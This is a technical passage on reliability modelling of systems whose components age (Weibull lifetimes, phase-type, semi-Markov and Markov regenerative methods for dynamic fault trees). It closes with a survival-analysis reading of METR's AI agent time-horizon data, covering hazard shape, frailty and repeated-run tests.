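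*Bridging Weibull Failure Models and CTMC Verification* (Wong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automates the conversion of Weibull lifetimes to phases for PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events in Markov chains. It applies the method to satellites, whose subsystems often have in-orbit failure times that a Weibull distribution fits better than an exponential. Analysts do not have to write out the phases by hand, but they still have to check the error of the fit in the first part of the mission.

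Budde and colleagues avoid phases by using their simulator, FIG, which accepts any continuous distribution for failures, repairs and dormancy. To observe rare system failures, FIG copies simulation runs that come close to one and gives each copy a smaller weight. When it copies a run, it draws new failure times for the components, conditional on how long each has already survived. Exponential lifetimes would make this conditioning trivial, since age would not matter.

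The simulator has restrictions too. An ordinary component may belong to only one spare gate, although several spare gates may share a spare. No component connected to a spare gate, spare or not, may depend on a trigger. The parallel computer above breaks this last rule because the failure of a network element makes processors in several spare gates unavailable.

### Phases that an inspection can see

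So far the phases have served only to match a lifetime distribution. In a fault maintenance tree, they represent levels of degradation that an inspector can observe, such as bearing wear that shows up as vibration. Besides the usual gates, the tree has an inspection module, which checks a component's level at set times, and a repair module, which returns the component to a better level if it has passed a threshold. Analysts use such trees to compare maintenance policies, weighing the cost of inspections against the failures they prevent.

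Suppose an engineer can see which of its two stages the component in the 1,000-hour example is in, inspects it every 100 hours on average, and restores it to new if it is worn. If the inspections occur at a constant rate, the model remains a Markov chain. A worn component fails at a rate of 0.002 per hour and is inspected at a rate of 0.01 per hour, so it fails before the next inspection with probability 1/6. Each passage through the new and worn phases lasts 583 hours on average, and it takes six passages on average for the component to fail. The mean life is therefore 3,500 hours, compared with 1,000 without inspection. The same inspections would not extend the life of a component with an exponential lifetime, because it has no worn phase to detect.

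Real inspections usually follow a calendar. With one exactly every 100 hours, a surviving component is new after each inspection and fails before the next with probability 0.0175. Its mean life is then about 5,670 hours. The Markov model gives a much lower figure because its random intervals are sometimes long. Replacing the constant inspection rate with several phases brings the intervals closer to a fixed length, but these phases also multiply the number of states. Alternatively, the analyst can simulate the tree with the exact schedule. Halving the fixed interval to 50 hours would nearly double the mean life, to about 10,670 hours.

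Observable phases are less ambiguous than fitted ones. Inspection records show the time spent at each level, so an engineer can estimate the rates without guessing which hidden route a component took. A repair that restores one level has a definite meaning. Inspecting warm spares in storage tests the assumption that they pass through the same levels as components in use, and shows how much more slowly they do so. However, the time spent at a level may not be exponentially distributed. If bearings usually stay worn for about 500 hours and rarely for much less, the worn level itself needs several phases, which an inspector cannot tell apart.

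## Semi-Markov models and the question of which clock a failure rate follows

If bearings usually stay worn for about 500 hours, an analyst can use a semi-Markov process to represent the worn level as one state instead of splitting it into phases. As in a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, but the time spent in a state, counted from entry, can have any distribution. The model needs far fewer states than a phase-type one, but every jump discards the history, including the ages of components that are still running.

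### Three clocks

A failure rate that changes has to change with something, and a reliability model can use three different clocks:

- System time is the number of hours since the mission began.
- Time in state is the number of hours since the model last jumped.
- Component age is the number of hours that a particular component has operated.

Wear-out depends on a component's age. System time and time in state are easier to calculate with, because one clock applies to the whole system, but they give the right failure rate only when they equal the component's age. If both components of the 1,000-hour pair run from the start, each one's age equals system time. If one is a cold spare, its age equals the time in state, because the model enters a new state when the spare is switched on.

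Often neither system time nor time in state is enough to track every component's age. Suppose two pumps share a cold reserve pump and one of the two fails at 600 hours. At 1,000 hours, the other original pump's age equals the system time, and the reserve's age of 400 hours equals the time in state. If the original pump then fails, the model jumps to a new state and the time in state resets to zero, so the reserve's age no longer matches either clock.

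The right kind of model therefore depends on both the lifetime distributions and how the spares are kept. Boyd's NASA tutorial, *An Introduction to Markov Modeling*, illustrates this with a single multiprocessor, which leads to different types of Markov model under different assumptions about failure rates and spares.

### Rates that follow system time

A non-homogeneous Markov chain keeps the states of an ordinary chain but lets the rates vary with system time, so that

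p′(t) = p(t)Q(t).

Trivedi and Bobbio (2017), in *Reliability and Availability Engineering*, stress that all the rates must follow the same global clock. A global clock suits systems that age as a whole, such as one of their examples, a server that leaks memory. The server's failure rate rises with the time since its last reboot, which resets everything at once.

The equation has a simple solution if all the rates rise and fall in proportion, so that Q(t) = g(t)W for a constant matrix W. Then

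p(t) = p(0)exp(W∫₀ᵗ g(u)du),

which is an ordinary Markov chain running at a varying speed. For identical components with hazard rate h(t), an analyst can take any formula for constant rates and replace λt with H(t), the integral of the hazard rate. Trivedi and Bobbio solve a system of two processors in this way. For the 1,000-hour component, H(1,000) = π/4, or 0.785. With both components running, the formula (1 − exp(−λt))² becomes (1 − exp(−0.785))² = 0.296, which is correct.

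This shortcut usually fails if the rates change in different proportions, because matrices do not in general commute. The analyst can then divide the mission into short intervals, hold each rate at its midpoint value, and use the final probabilities of one interval as the initial probabilities of the next. Trivedi and Bobbio find that intervals of 0.5 years and 0.01 years give almost the same reliability curve for two Weibull processors with repair. Their model requires repairs to be short and to leave a processor's age unchanged, so that the processors remain as old as the system.

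A cold spare breaks the same requirement. With 0.785 in place of λt, the constant-rate formula 1 − (1 + λt)exp(−λt) gives a failure probability of 1 − 1.785exp(−0.785) = 0.186 at 1,000 hours, about two and a half times the true 0.0757. The model treats the spare as if it had been aging on the shelf since the start of the mission, although it could not fail there.

The error at 100 hours is a factor of three. The non-homogeneous chain gives 0.0000307, the same figure as the exponential model calibrated to one component's failure probability at 100 hours. The two must agree because the formula depends on the hazard rate only through H(100), which the calibration fixed. For a given mission time, letting the rates vary is therefore no more accurate for the cold pair than using a calibrated constant rate.

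### The semi-Markov kernel

The semi-Markov kernel is the set of functions Q_ij(t), where Q_ij(t) is the probability that a process that has just entered state i makes its next jump to state j within time t. These are probabilities, unlike the entries of a Markov chain's generator matrix Q, which are rates. As t grows, Q_ij(t) approaches the probability that the next jump is to j, regardless of when it happens. Summing Q_ij(t) over all j gives G_i(t), the probability that the process leaves state i within time t of entering it.

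According to Grabski (2007), in *Applications of semi-Markov processes in reliability*, Paul Lévy, W. L. Smith and Lajos Takács introduced these processes independently in 1954 and 1955. An ordinary Markov chain is the special case in which

Q_ij(t) = p_ij(1 − exp(−λ_i t)),

where p_ij is the probability that j follows i and λ_i is the total rate of leaving i.

Now let P_ij(t) be the probability that a process which enters i at time zero is in j at time t. It satisfies the Markov renewal equation,

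P_ij(t) = δ_ij(1 − G_i(t)) + Σ_k ∫₀ᵗ P_kj(t − u)dQ_ik(u),

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. The term before the sum covers the case in which no jump has happened yet, so that the process is still in i. The sum covers every possible first jump, to some state k at some time u. After it, t − u hours remain, and the equation treats the process as if it had only just started in k. A semi-Markov model is correct if this fresh start is correct at every jump.

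For the cold spare pair, the chain goes from state 0 (primary running) to state 1 (spare running) and then to the failed state. Both jumps follow the component's lifetime distribution F, and the renewal equation reduces to

P_0F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(u)F(t − u)du.

The spare really is new when it takes over, so the result is exact: 0.0757 at 1,000 hours.

There are two ways to solve the equation in larger models. One is the Laplace–Stieltjes transform, which replaces each function A(t) with

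Ã(s) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−st)dA(t).

It turns the integrals over u into products, and the renewal equation becomes a set of linear equations with the solution

P̃(s) = (I − Q̃(s))⁻¹(I − G̃(s)),

where G̃(s) is a diagonal matrix. For exponential components, each jump of the cold pair has the transform λ/(λ + s). The product λ²/(λ + s)² belongs to the familiar distribution 1 − (1 + λt)exp(−λt). Weibull lifetimes seldom have a transform that one can invert by hand, and Grabski warns that getting back from s to t is much harder than solving the linear equations. Mean lives don't require the inversion, since they follow from linear equations in the mean time spent in each state.

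The other way is numerical convolution. For the cold pair, this method divides the 1,000 hours into ten intervals and multiplies the probability that the primary fails in each interval by the probability that a new spare fails in the time left after the interval's midpoint. The ten products add up to 0.0759, within 0.3% of the exact value. Ten intervals of 10 hours give the 100-hour result to within 1%, whereas a four-phase fit to the mean and variance understated it by a factor of 60. The convolution is more accurate because it uses the Weibull distribution itself, which avoids fitting errors in the early part of the curve.

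### Choosing when the process starts afresh

An analyst can partly choose which events count as jumps, and the choice can determine whether a semi-Markov model is valid. Grabski shows this with a repairable cold-standby pair. When the running component fails, a switch brings in the spare, and a single repairer starts restoring the failed component to as-good-as-new condition. The system fails if the switch does not work, or if the running component fails before the repair is finished.

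Grabski's model jumps only at component failures and after replacement of the whole system. At each component failure that the system survives, a new component starts to run and a new repair begins, so every clock starts from zero. If the model also jumped at each completed repair, it would not be semi-Markov, because the other component would already have been running for some time and its age matters. Repair time affects the model only through the probability that the repair finishes before the next failure.

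Let m be the mean life of a component, a the probability that the switch works, and p the probability that the switch works and the repair finishes in time. The mean life of the system is

m(1 + a/(1 − p)).

The first component lasts m hours on average. If the switch works, the system runs for an average of 1/(1 − p) more component lifetimes before it fails.

In this formula, the lifetime distribution can change the system's mean life more than tenfold. Suppose the components are Weibull with a mean life of 1,000 hours, the switch is perfect and repairs always take 100 hours. The probability that a new component fails before the repair is finished is 0.00782, so the system lasts about 129,000 hours on average. With exponential components of the same mean, that probability is 0.0952 and the system lasts only 11,500 hours on average. If the switch fails one time in a hundred, the mean life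 with the Weibull components drops to about 57,000 hours, so improving the switch may help more than speeding up the repairs.

### What the wrong clock does

When both components run from the start, no choice of jumps makes the semi-Markov model valid. The time of the first failure has density 2f(u)R(u), because either component can fail at u while the other is still working. The survivor is then u hours old, but the model gives it the lifetime of a new component. Its failure probability for the pair is

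∫₀ᵗ 2f(u)R(u)F(t − u)du,

which comes to 0.131 at 1,000 hours, less than half of the true 0.296. In effect, the model assumes that the first failure renews the surviving component.

A system that needs two running components and has one cold spare shows what happens when two ages matter at once. It survives to time t if both original components last that long. It also survives if one of them fails at some time u, the other lasts until t, and the spare lasts for the remaining t − u hours. Its reliability is therefore

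R(t)² + 2R(t)∫₀ᵗ f(u)R(t − u)du.

For the 1,000-hour components, this gives a failure probability of 0.365 at 1,000 hours. The table compares the exact results with those from the two simpler clocks.

| System | System time | Time in state | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two running, one needed | 0.296 | 0.131 | 0.296 |
| One running, one cold spare | 0.186 | 0.0757 | 0.0757 |
| Two running and needed, one cold spare | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.365 |

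In the last row, system time overstates the spare's age, while time in state understates the original survivor's age. Because the hazard rate rises with age, calculating with both clocks gives a lower and an upper bound in this case.

For short missions, the error depends only on the Weibull shape k. Restarting the survivor's clock understates the failure probability of two running components by a factor of

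Γ(2k + 1)/(2Γ(k + 1)²).

Using system time overstates that of the cold pair by the same factor, which is 1 for exponential components, 3 for shape 2 and 10 for shape 3. For shapes below 1 the factor is less than 1, so the errors change direction.

Priority-AND gates have the same problem. Manno's thesis, *Reliability Modelling of Complex Systems*, explains when a semi-Markov model can handle a gate with one exponential and one non-exponential input. The model works if the exponential component is on the right, because the gate fails only when the right input outlives the left, and an exponential component that has survived is as good as new. If the non-exponential component is on the right, its remaining lifetime depends on how long the model stayed in its initial state, which the semi-Markov process does not retain after the jump.

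### A semi-Markov model for every gate

Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi (2020), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Dynamic Fault Trees Solution Through Semi-Markov Process*, give a general semi-Markov method for dynamic fault trees. They solve a tree from the bottom up, one gate at a time, and pass each gate's failure-time distribution to the gate above. One five-state template covers the dynamic gates. Its states are both inputs working, only the left working, only the right working, gate failed, and both inputs failed but the gate not failed, as happens when the inputs of a priority-AND gate fail in the wrong order. Four parameters adapt the template to a particular gate by specifying the spare's dormancy, whether priority matters, whether the inputs can fail only in sequence, and how likely a switch is to work. A trigger needs no gate of its own, because the method includes its effect directly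 in the jumps between states.

Each calculation involves at most five states, and the work grows in proportion to the number of gates. In the ten-event tree mentioned earlier, these calculations replace a Markov chain of 160 states. The method requires each gate's inputs to be independent of each other, and the template must deal correctly with any input that is still working after the other has failed.

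The printed equations treat the surviving component as new when the other one fails. For the priority-AND gate, Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi define the transition from "left input failed" to "gate failed" as the probability that the right input fails within t hours, counted from the left input's failure. This is correct for cold spares and for any gate whose surviving input has an exponential lifetime, but not for an ageing component that has been running from the start. Two 1,000-hour components in a priority-AND gate fail in the required order within 1,000 hours with probability 0.148, but the equation gives 0.066. The error does not affect static gates, because the method solves them with the ordinary product rules. The method therefore gives the same pair a failure probability of 0.296 when it is modelled as an AND gate and 0.131 when it is modelled as a hot spare gate.

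Five of the method's six test cases use only exponential lifetimes, so the set provides little evidence about this problem. It does show how accurate the gate-by-gate approach is in other respects.

| Test case | Time (hours) | Semi-Markov method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority-AND over ten components | 1,000 | 0.3630 | 0.363 (published value) |
| Tree with a repeated component | 100 | 0.451 | 0.493 (Galileo), 0.600 (simulation), 0.600 (formula by Yuge and Yanagi) |
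| Heart-assist device | 100,000 | 0.3635 | 0.3650 (Bayesian network) |
| Aircraft fuel system | 100 | 0.0526 | 0.0500 (Petri net), 0.0453 (Bayesian network) |
| Aircraft fuel system | 1,000 | 0.891 | 0.875 (Petri net), 0.850 (Bayesian network) |

The heart-assist device has a shared reserve pump, which the template cannot represent, so the analyst first has to redraw that part of the tree with a special load-sharing gate. The largest model then has 5 states, compared with 8 in Galileo and 36 in Coral, another program for dynamic trees. The remaining exponential case, a small repairable tree, gives a curve close to that of the full Markov chain, but Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi do not claim that the method will work for other repairable trees.

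The weakest result is for the tree with a repeated component. Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi take Galileo as the reference and conclude that their method is closer to it than the simulation and the formula are. But the simulation and the formula agree to within 0.0002 at every time in the comparison. Two such different methods are unlikely to share the same error by chance, so Galileo may have solved a slightly different tree. Compared with the simulation, the semi-Markov result is a quarter too low at 100 hours. This error arises because the method treats the two appearances of one component as independent, and it has nothing to do with ageing.

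Only one test has non-exponential lifetimes. It reuses the ten-event tree, with Weibull lifetimes for three components, and its curve coincides with that of an algebraic method. The exponential version of the tree can be identified from its published failure probability, 0.363024. An AND gate over the five fast-failing components on the left and an OR gate over the five slower ones on the right give exactly this number. All three Weibull components are on the right, where the printed equation should give wrong results.

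If the published parameters, 0.1 and 20, are read as a shape and a scale in hours, the correct failure probability at 300 hours is 0.0084, but restarting the right input at the jump gives 0.0168. The published plot goes up to only 0.009, so its curve matches the correct calculation and not the printed equation. Perhaps the program handles this case differently from the equation. Aslansefat's 2023 thesis, *Addressing Complexity and Intelligence in Systems Dependability Evaluation*, includes the method and lists a public repository with the code, so a user can check how the code treats the surviving input before applying it to components that age. Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi state that semi-Markov processes are limited when several events with general distributions run at the same time, and they recommend Markov regenerative processes or phase-type approximations for such trees.

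### Replacing a solved gate with a Weibull distribution

Any method that solves a fault tree gate by gate needs a compact way to pass each result to the gate above. The simplest is to replace the solved gate with an exponential component. Manno tests this on a priority-AND gate whose left input is an AND gate over two components and whose right input is a third component. All three components have the same constant failure rate λ. Manno replaces the AND gate with an exponential component that has the same mean lifetime. This is only an approximation, because the lifetime of an AND gate over two exponential components is not exponential.

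| λ × mission time | Exact failure probability | With exponential replacement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.399 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.000287 | 0.00305 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.000000328 | 0.0000331 | 101 |

As with ageing components, the error is worst for short missions, because the AND gate's failure probability is initially proportional to t², while the replacement's is initially proportional to t.

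In *A Weibull-based compositional approach for hierarchical dynamic fault trees*, Chiacchio, Cacioppo and colleagues (2013) use a Weibull distribution instead. Their algorithm is meant for trees without repair whose components can have any lifetime distribution, and they report that simulation and analytical results confirm it. In Manno's example, the Weibull's extra parameter reduces the error by an amount that depends on the fit. A Weibull with the AND gate's mean and variance has a shape of about 1.36. For a mission of 0.1/λ, it gives a failure probability of 0.00089, which is three times too high instead of eleven times. A Weibull with shape 2 and scale 1/λ, chosen to match the start of the curve, gives 0.00031, which is only 7% too high.

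This kind of composition and the five-state template solve different problems. A fitted Weibull keeps the description of each subtree small, but the gate above still has to use the right clock. If both inputs of a priority-AND gate run from the start, integrating F_L(u)f_R(u) over the mission avoids the restart, where L and R are the left and right inputs. The survivor's age isn't needed because the integral depends only on when the right input fails and whether the left one has failed by then. This works for any two independent distributions, including fitted ones.

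A fitted Weibull, like a reduced phase-type chain, can replace only a subtree that shares nothing with the rest of the tree. Priority-AND gates need extra care because a Weibull failure probability always approaches 1, while the gate in Manno's example has only a 1/3 probability of ever failing. A Weibull can represent such a gate only up to a chosen mission time, or when combined with a separate probability that the gate ever fails.

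### Keeping several ages at once

The direct way to model wear-out is to include the ages in the state. This is the method of supplementary variables. For the cold pair, let p₁(t, a) be the probability density for the spare running at system time t with age a. While the spare runs, t and a increase together and the density falls at the spare's hazard rate, so

∂p₁/∂t + ∂p₁/∂a = −h(a)p₁.

New probability enters at age zero, when the primary fails, so p₁(t, 0) = f(t). The solution is p₁(t, a) = f(t − a)R(a), because the primary failed at time t − a and the spare has lasted since then. Integrating over the age a gives the same term as the convolution.

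The amount of computation depends on how many running components started at different times. Ten components that have all run since the start need no age variables, because system time gives the age of each. Each spare switched on later adds an age variable. Dividing each age into 100 steps gives 100 values to track for one running spare and a million for three, for each combination of working and failed components. The method is exact except for the error introduced by the steps, and it is practical for one or two spares.

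A Markov regenerative process avoids storing ages by relying on occasional moments at which the future depends only on the state. The state may also change between these moments, which a semi-Markov process does not allow. In Grabski's repairable pair, every component failure is such a moment and the end of a repair is a change in between. The analyst needs two sets of functions. K_ij(t) plays the part of the semi-Markov kernel from one regeneration to the next, and E_ij(t) is the probability of being in state j at time t with no regeneration so far. The state probabilities V_ij(t) then satisfy

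V_ij(t) = E_ij(t) + Σ_k ∫₀ᵗ V_kj(t − u)dK_ik(u).

The hard part is finding E and K. If only one non-exponential clock runs at a time, an ordinary Markov chain describes the process between regenerations. If several run at once, E and K can be as hard to calculate as the original problem. For two ageing components that run together without repair, the only regeneration is at the start of the mission, so E must contain the whole solution.

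Generalised semi-Markov processes give each possible event its own clock, which keeps running when other events change the state. These clocks track each component's age exactly, with any number of spares and any repair policy. But Manno notes that analytical solutions exist only if the number of general clocks running together, their distributions and the number of states are restricted. Analysts usually simulate these processes instead.

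Manno's thesis includes a fault tree with twelve basic events for an alkylation plant. Simulating it 100 million times in a spreadsheet took about nine hours on a laptop from around 2011, while a commercial program solved the same tree in half an hour. For the cold 1,000-hour pair and a 100-hour mission, 100 million runs would produce about 1,000 system failures and estimate the probability with a standard error of about 3%. The splitting technique in the FIG simulator can reduce the number of runs needed.

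Phase-type expansion also stores an age for every component, but only approximately, as the phase the component has reached. Its advantage is that ordinary Markov chain software can solve the resulting model. The system that needs two components and has one cold spare is a good test, since neither simple clock gives the right answer. With the four-phase fit to the mean and variance, the chain has 33 states and gives a failure probability of 0.375 at 1,000 hours, within 3% of the exact 0.365. The spare starts in its early phases while the original component keeps the phase it has reached, so the chain needs no special rule about clocks.

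The same holds for repair. The two-processor system of Frattini and colleagues is neither a semi-Markov process nor a non-homogeneous chain if repairs make a processor as good as new. After a repair, one processor is new and the other's age depends on both how long it has run alone and how long it has run alongside its partner. Frattini and colleagues replace each Weibull lifetime with four equal stages and obtain a mean system life of 4.39 years, about 5% below the 4.62 years from their simulation. This is not a very demanding test of the approximation, because roughly nine in ten system failures come from a single processor failure that the recovery mechanism misses. The rate of such failures depends mainly on a processor's mean life and much less on the shape of its lifetime distribution.

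Manno considers phase-type expansion impractical even for ordinary trees, because the chain for a single component can be too large. For moderate wear-out, however, the size of the chain depends mainly on how many components run together. Ten working components with four phases each have about a million combinations of phases, even if they started together and have the same age, while a model that uses system time needs only one state for them. But each additional cold spare complicates an exact calculation with ages more than it complicates a phase-type chain, because a waiting spare has no phases to track.

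The methods also differ in their errors for short missions. Convolution and supplementary variables use the lifetime distribution itself, so the analyst can make the error as small as needed by using smaller steps. Adding phases to a moment fit does not guarantee the same improvement. Tracking the parts' ages exactly is therefore usually better for a system with few spares and a mission much shorter than the mean life of its parts. For larger systems with many spares or frequent repairs, the analyst can use phases after checking the fit at the mission time.

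## What task-length data say about the failure rate of AI agents

An analyst choosing among these models for an AI agent has to know how the agent's failure rate changes during a task. Most of the published evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests agents on software tasks of different lengths. For each agent, METR plots a horizon curve, which shows the probability of success against the time a skilled human needs for the task. The curve falls because agents fail more often on longer tasks. Since 2025 several researchers have treated it as a reliability curve R(t). They have concluded first that an agent's failure rate is constant, then that it falls during a task, and then that it may rise.

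### How METR builds a horizon curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. They collected 170 tasks that take humans between one second and 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes 3 seconds, for example, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. The curve then takes three steps:

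1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times or, where nobody produced a usable time, an estimate.
2. The agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure.
3. A logistic regression relates the success rate to the logarithm of the task's length.

The fitted success probability for a task of length t is

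1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β),

where β sets how steeply the curve falls and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. Setting it to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of T₅₀/4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The time axis measures human work, not the agent's steps, tokens or running hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The axis therefore matches none of the three clocks in a reliability model, and a distribution shape fitted on it need not hold on the agent's own clock. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate per step, and the number of steps grows as the human time to the power 0.6.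 Doubling the human time then multiplies the steps by only about 1.5, and the success rate follows a Weibull curve of shape 0.6 in human time, even though the hazard per step is constant.

A horizon curve also contains no failure times. Each run yields only a success or failure on the whole task, and each task has only one length. It is as if an engineer ran one type of pump for 100 hours and another for 1,000, recorded which survived, and drew a single reliability curve through the results.

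### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest survival model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The failure rate would be constant if a task were a long chain of subtasks, each with the same small, independent risk per minute, and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

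Under the exponential model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough, given the noise. Exponential curves also fitted the success rates of six agents about as well as METR's log-logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. But Ord compared the fits on a graph and called for a formal test.

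In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's estimates of the shape parameter as about 0.37 for humans and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. These are all below 1, which implies a falling hazard rate. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1, with most near 0.6. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

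The table shows what the shape implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Weibull shape | Success on 12-minute tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 104 seconds |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 6 seconds |
| 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.08 seconds |

A lower shape parameter means more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones, which accounts for a pattern Ord noticed in 2025. Humans succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. For the 12-hour tasks, a constant hazard predicts 6% success, while a shape parameter of 0.37 predicts 22%.

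The last column shows how little the data constrain high reliability. Ord finds that the log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, yet its 99% horizon is twenty times as long. Some of that gap must already be present well below 99%, because a Weibull curve of shape 0.6 and a log-logistic curve that agreed at both 50% and 80% would have 99% horizons differing by a factor of only 2.2. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible in advance, but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. METR went further in a January 2026 note, saying that nobody can fit them without much larger and better benchmarks. Each range of task lengths would need about 300 highly varied tasks, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

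The falling hazard may not hold generally either, since *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability on another set of tasks falls more than proportionally as task duration increases.

### Easy and hard tasks

Zhao objected in November 2026 that differences between tasks can produce a falling curve of this kind even if the hazard rate is constant within every task. Suppose half of the tasks are easy for the agent, with 0.1 failures per human hour, and half are hard, with 1 per hour. The pooled hazard rate starts at the average, 0.55. When tasks take three human hours, the agent succeeds on 74% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Nearly all the successes are then on easy tasks, so the pooled hazard rate falls to about 0.16. The batch of components in which one in ten was defective had a falling hazard rate for the same reason.

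An unobserved factor that makes some units or tasks more failure-prone throughout is known as frailty. Ord raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao works out how much frailty can obscure the hazard within tasks. The model multiplies each task's cumulative hazard by its own frailty, and the hazard within a task follows a Weibull distribution of shape k. If frailty has the same distribution at every task length, pooling tasks can make the curve flatter than the individual tasks' curves but never steeper. A pooled Weibull curve of shape 0.6 is therefore compatible with any k of 0.6 or more, including a constant hazard (k = 1) and a strongly rising one (k = 2). Similarly, a log-logistic curve of shape β is compatible with any k of at least β, so a constant hazard within tasks is possible whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues usually found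 a ratio in this range.

There is good evidence that tasks of equal length do differ this much. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third of tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, fails every time on another third and has mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when an agent in METR's data ran a task repeatedly, all its runs had the same outcome 83% of the time. If runs were independent and only the task's length mattered, this figure would be about 60%.

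Jonas Moss reached a similar conclusion in February 2026 with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Moss's model allows a task to be harder or easier for agents than its human time suggests. According to Zhao's summary, the 80% horizon then differs by about a factor of ten between a task of typical difficulty for its length and one drawn at random. In the example above, the 80% horizon is 134 minutes for easy tasks, 13 for hard ones and 26 for a random task. The spread in difficulty also matters for redundancy, because two agents that attempt the same hard task are likely to both fail.

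The human curve pools people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty, and Ord noted in 2025 that this alone could make it fall more slowly. The gap between 0.37 and 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that humans recover from their mistakes better than agents do.

### Other reasons for a shallow curve

In March 2026 METR published a note on how its horizons depend on the choice of statistical model. Two of the problems it describes also affect the fitted shape.

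Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on such tasks, so a few failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled. Such failures also lower the shape parameter of a Weibull curve. If an agent fails 5% of tasks of any length and otherwise has a constant hazard with a half-life of one hour, a Weibull curve through its success rates at 6 minutes and one hour has a shape of 0.79.

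The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings lie within a factor of three of the true length, and that 80% of the estimates used for untimed tasks lie within a factor of four. A task recorded as one hour may really take 20 minutes or three hours, and such errors make a steep fall in the success rate look gradual. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. The problem is worst for long tasks, most of which no human has completed under timed conditions.

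METR also compared how well about a dozen curves predict results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and the usual log-logistic did about equally well. The best was a log-logistic with the same steepness for every agent, which suggests that the differences in steepness between agents are mostly noise. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

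Nguyen and Fithian relaxed another assumption, that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to linear elsewhere. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the log-logistic with common steepness on all twelve measures they tried. If the curves are read as survival curves, the flat stretch would mean that an agent that has completed the first 2 minutes of human work has almost no risk of failing in the next 28. It seems more likely that the tasks in this range differ in kind, rather than the longer ones being shorter ones with more work added.

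### What agreement between runs reveals

Zhao proposes using repeated runs of the same task to separate frailty from a changing hazard. If a task of length t has a constant hazard rate λ, one run succeeds with probability exp(−λt), and two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2λt). One run of an equally difficult task twice as long has the same probability of success. This equality holds for every λ, so it also holds when averaged over easy and hard tasks. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed with probability 0.477, and so does one run of a two-hour task.

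With a within-task shape of k, the cumulative hazard grows as tᵏ. Two runs double it, and so does making the task 2^(1/k) times as long. If S₁(t) is the probability that one run succeeds and S₂(t) the probability that both of two runs do, then

S₂(t) = S₁(2^(1/k) t).

When task length is plotted in doublings, the two-success curve is the one-success curve shifted left by 1/k doublings. A shift of one doubling indicates a constant hazard, a larger shift indicates a falling hazard, and a smaller shift indicates a rising hazard.

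This is because a rising hazard makes each task's success probability drop sharply from near 1 to near 0 as its length grows. At any given length, most tasks are then solved either almost always or almost never, so repeated runs agree. In Zhao's example, k = 0.8, 1 and 2 can all produce the same log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, but at the 50% horizon two runs both succeed with probability 0.33, 0.37 and 0.43 respectively. For a rough comparison, suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the third of tasks in that group where its results are mixed. One run then succeeds on 50% of the whole group and two runs both succeed on 42%, close to the figure for k = 2. But the differences are small, and METR has only a few hundred tasks to measure them with.

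Zhao applied the test to METR's two public data releases, TH1.0 (170 tasks) and TH1.1 (228 tasks). The releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent. A 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1 would indicate a falling hazard, but no model has such an interval in either release. Zhao points out that this result does not rule out a falling hazard.

Zhao defines frontier models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. For some of these models, the intervals lie entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. The table shows how many.

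| Data used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
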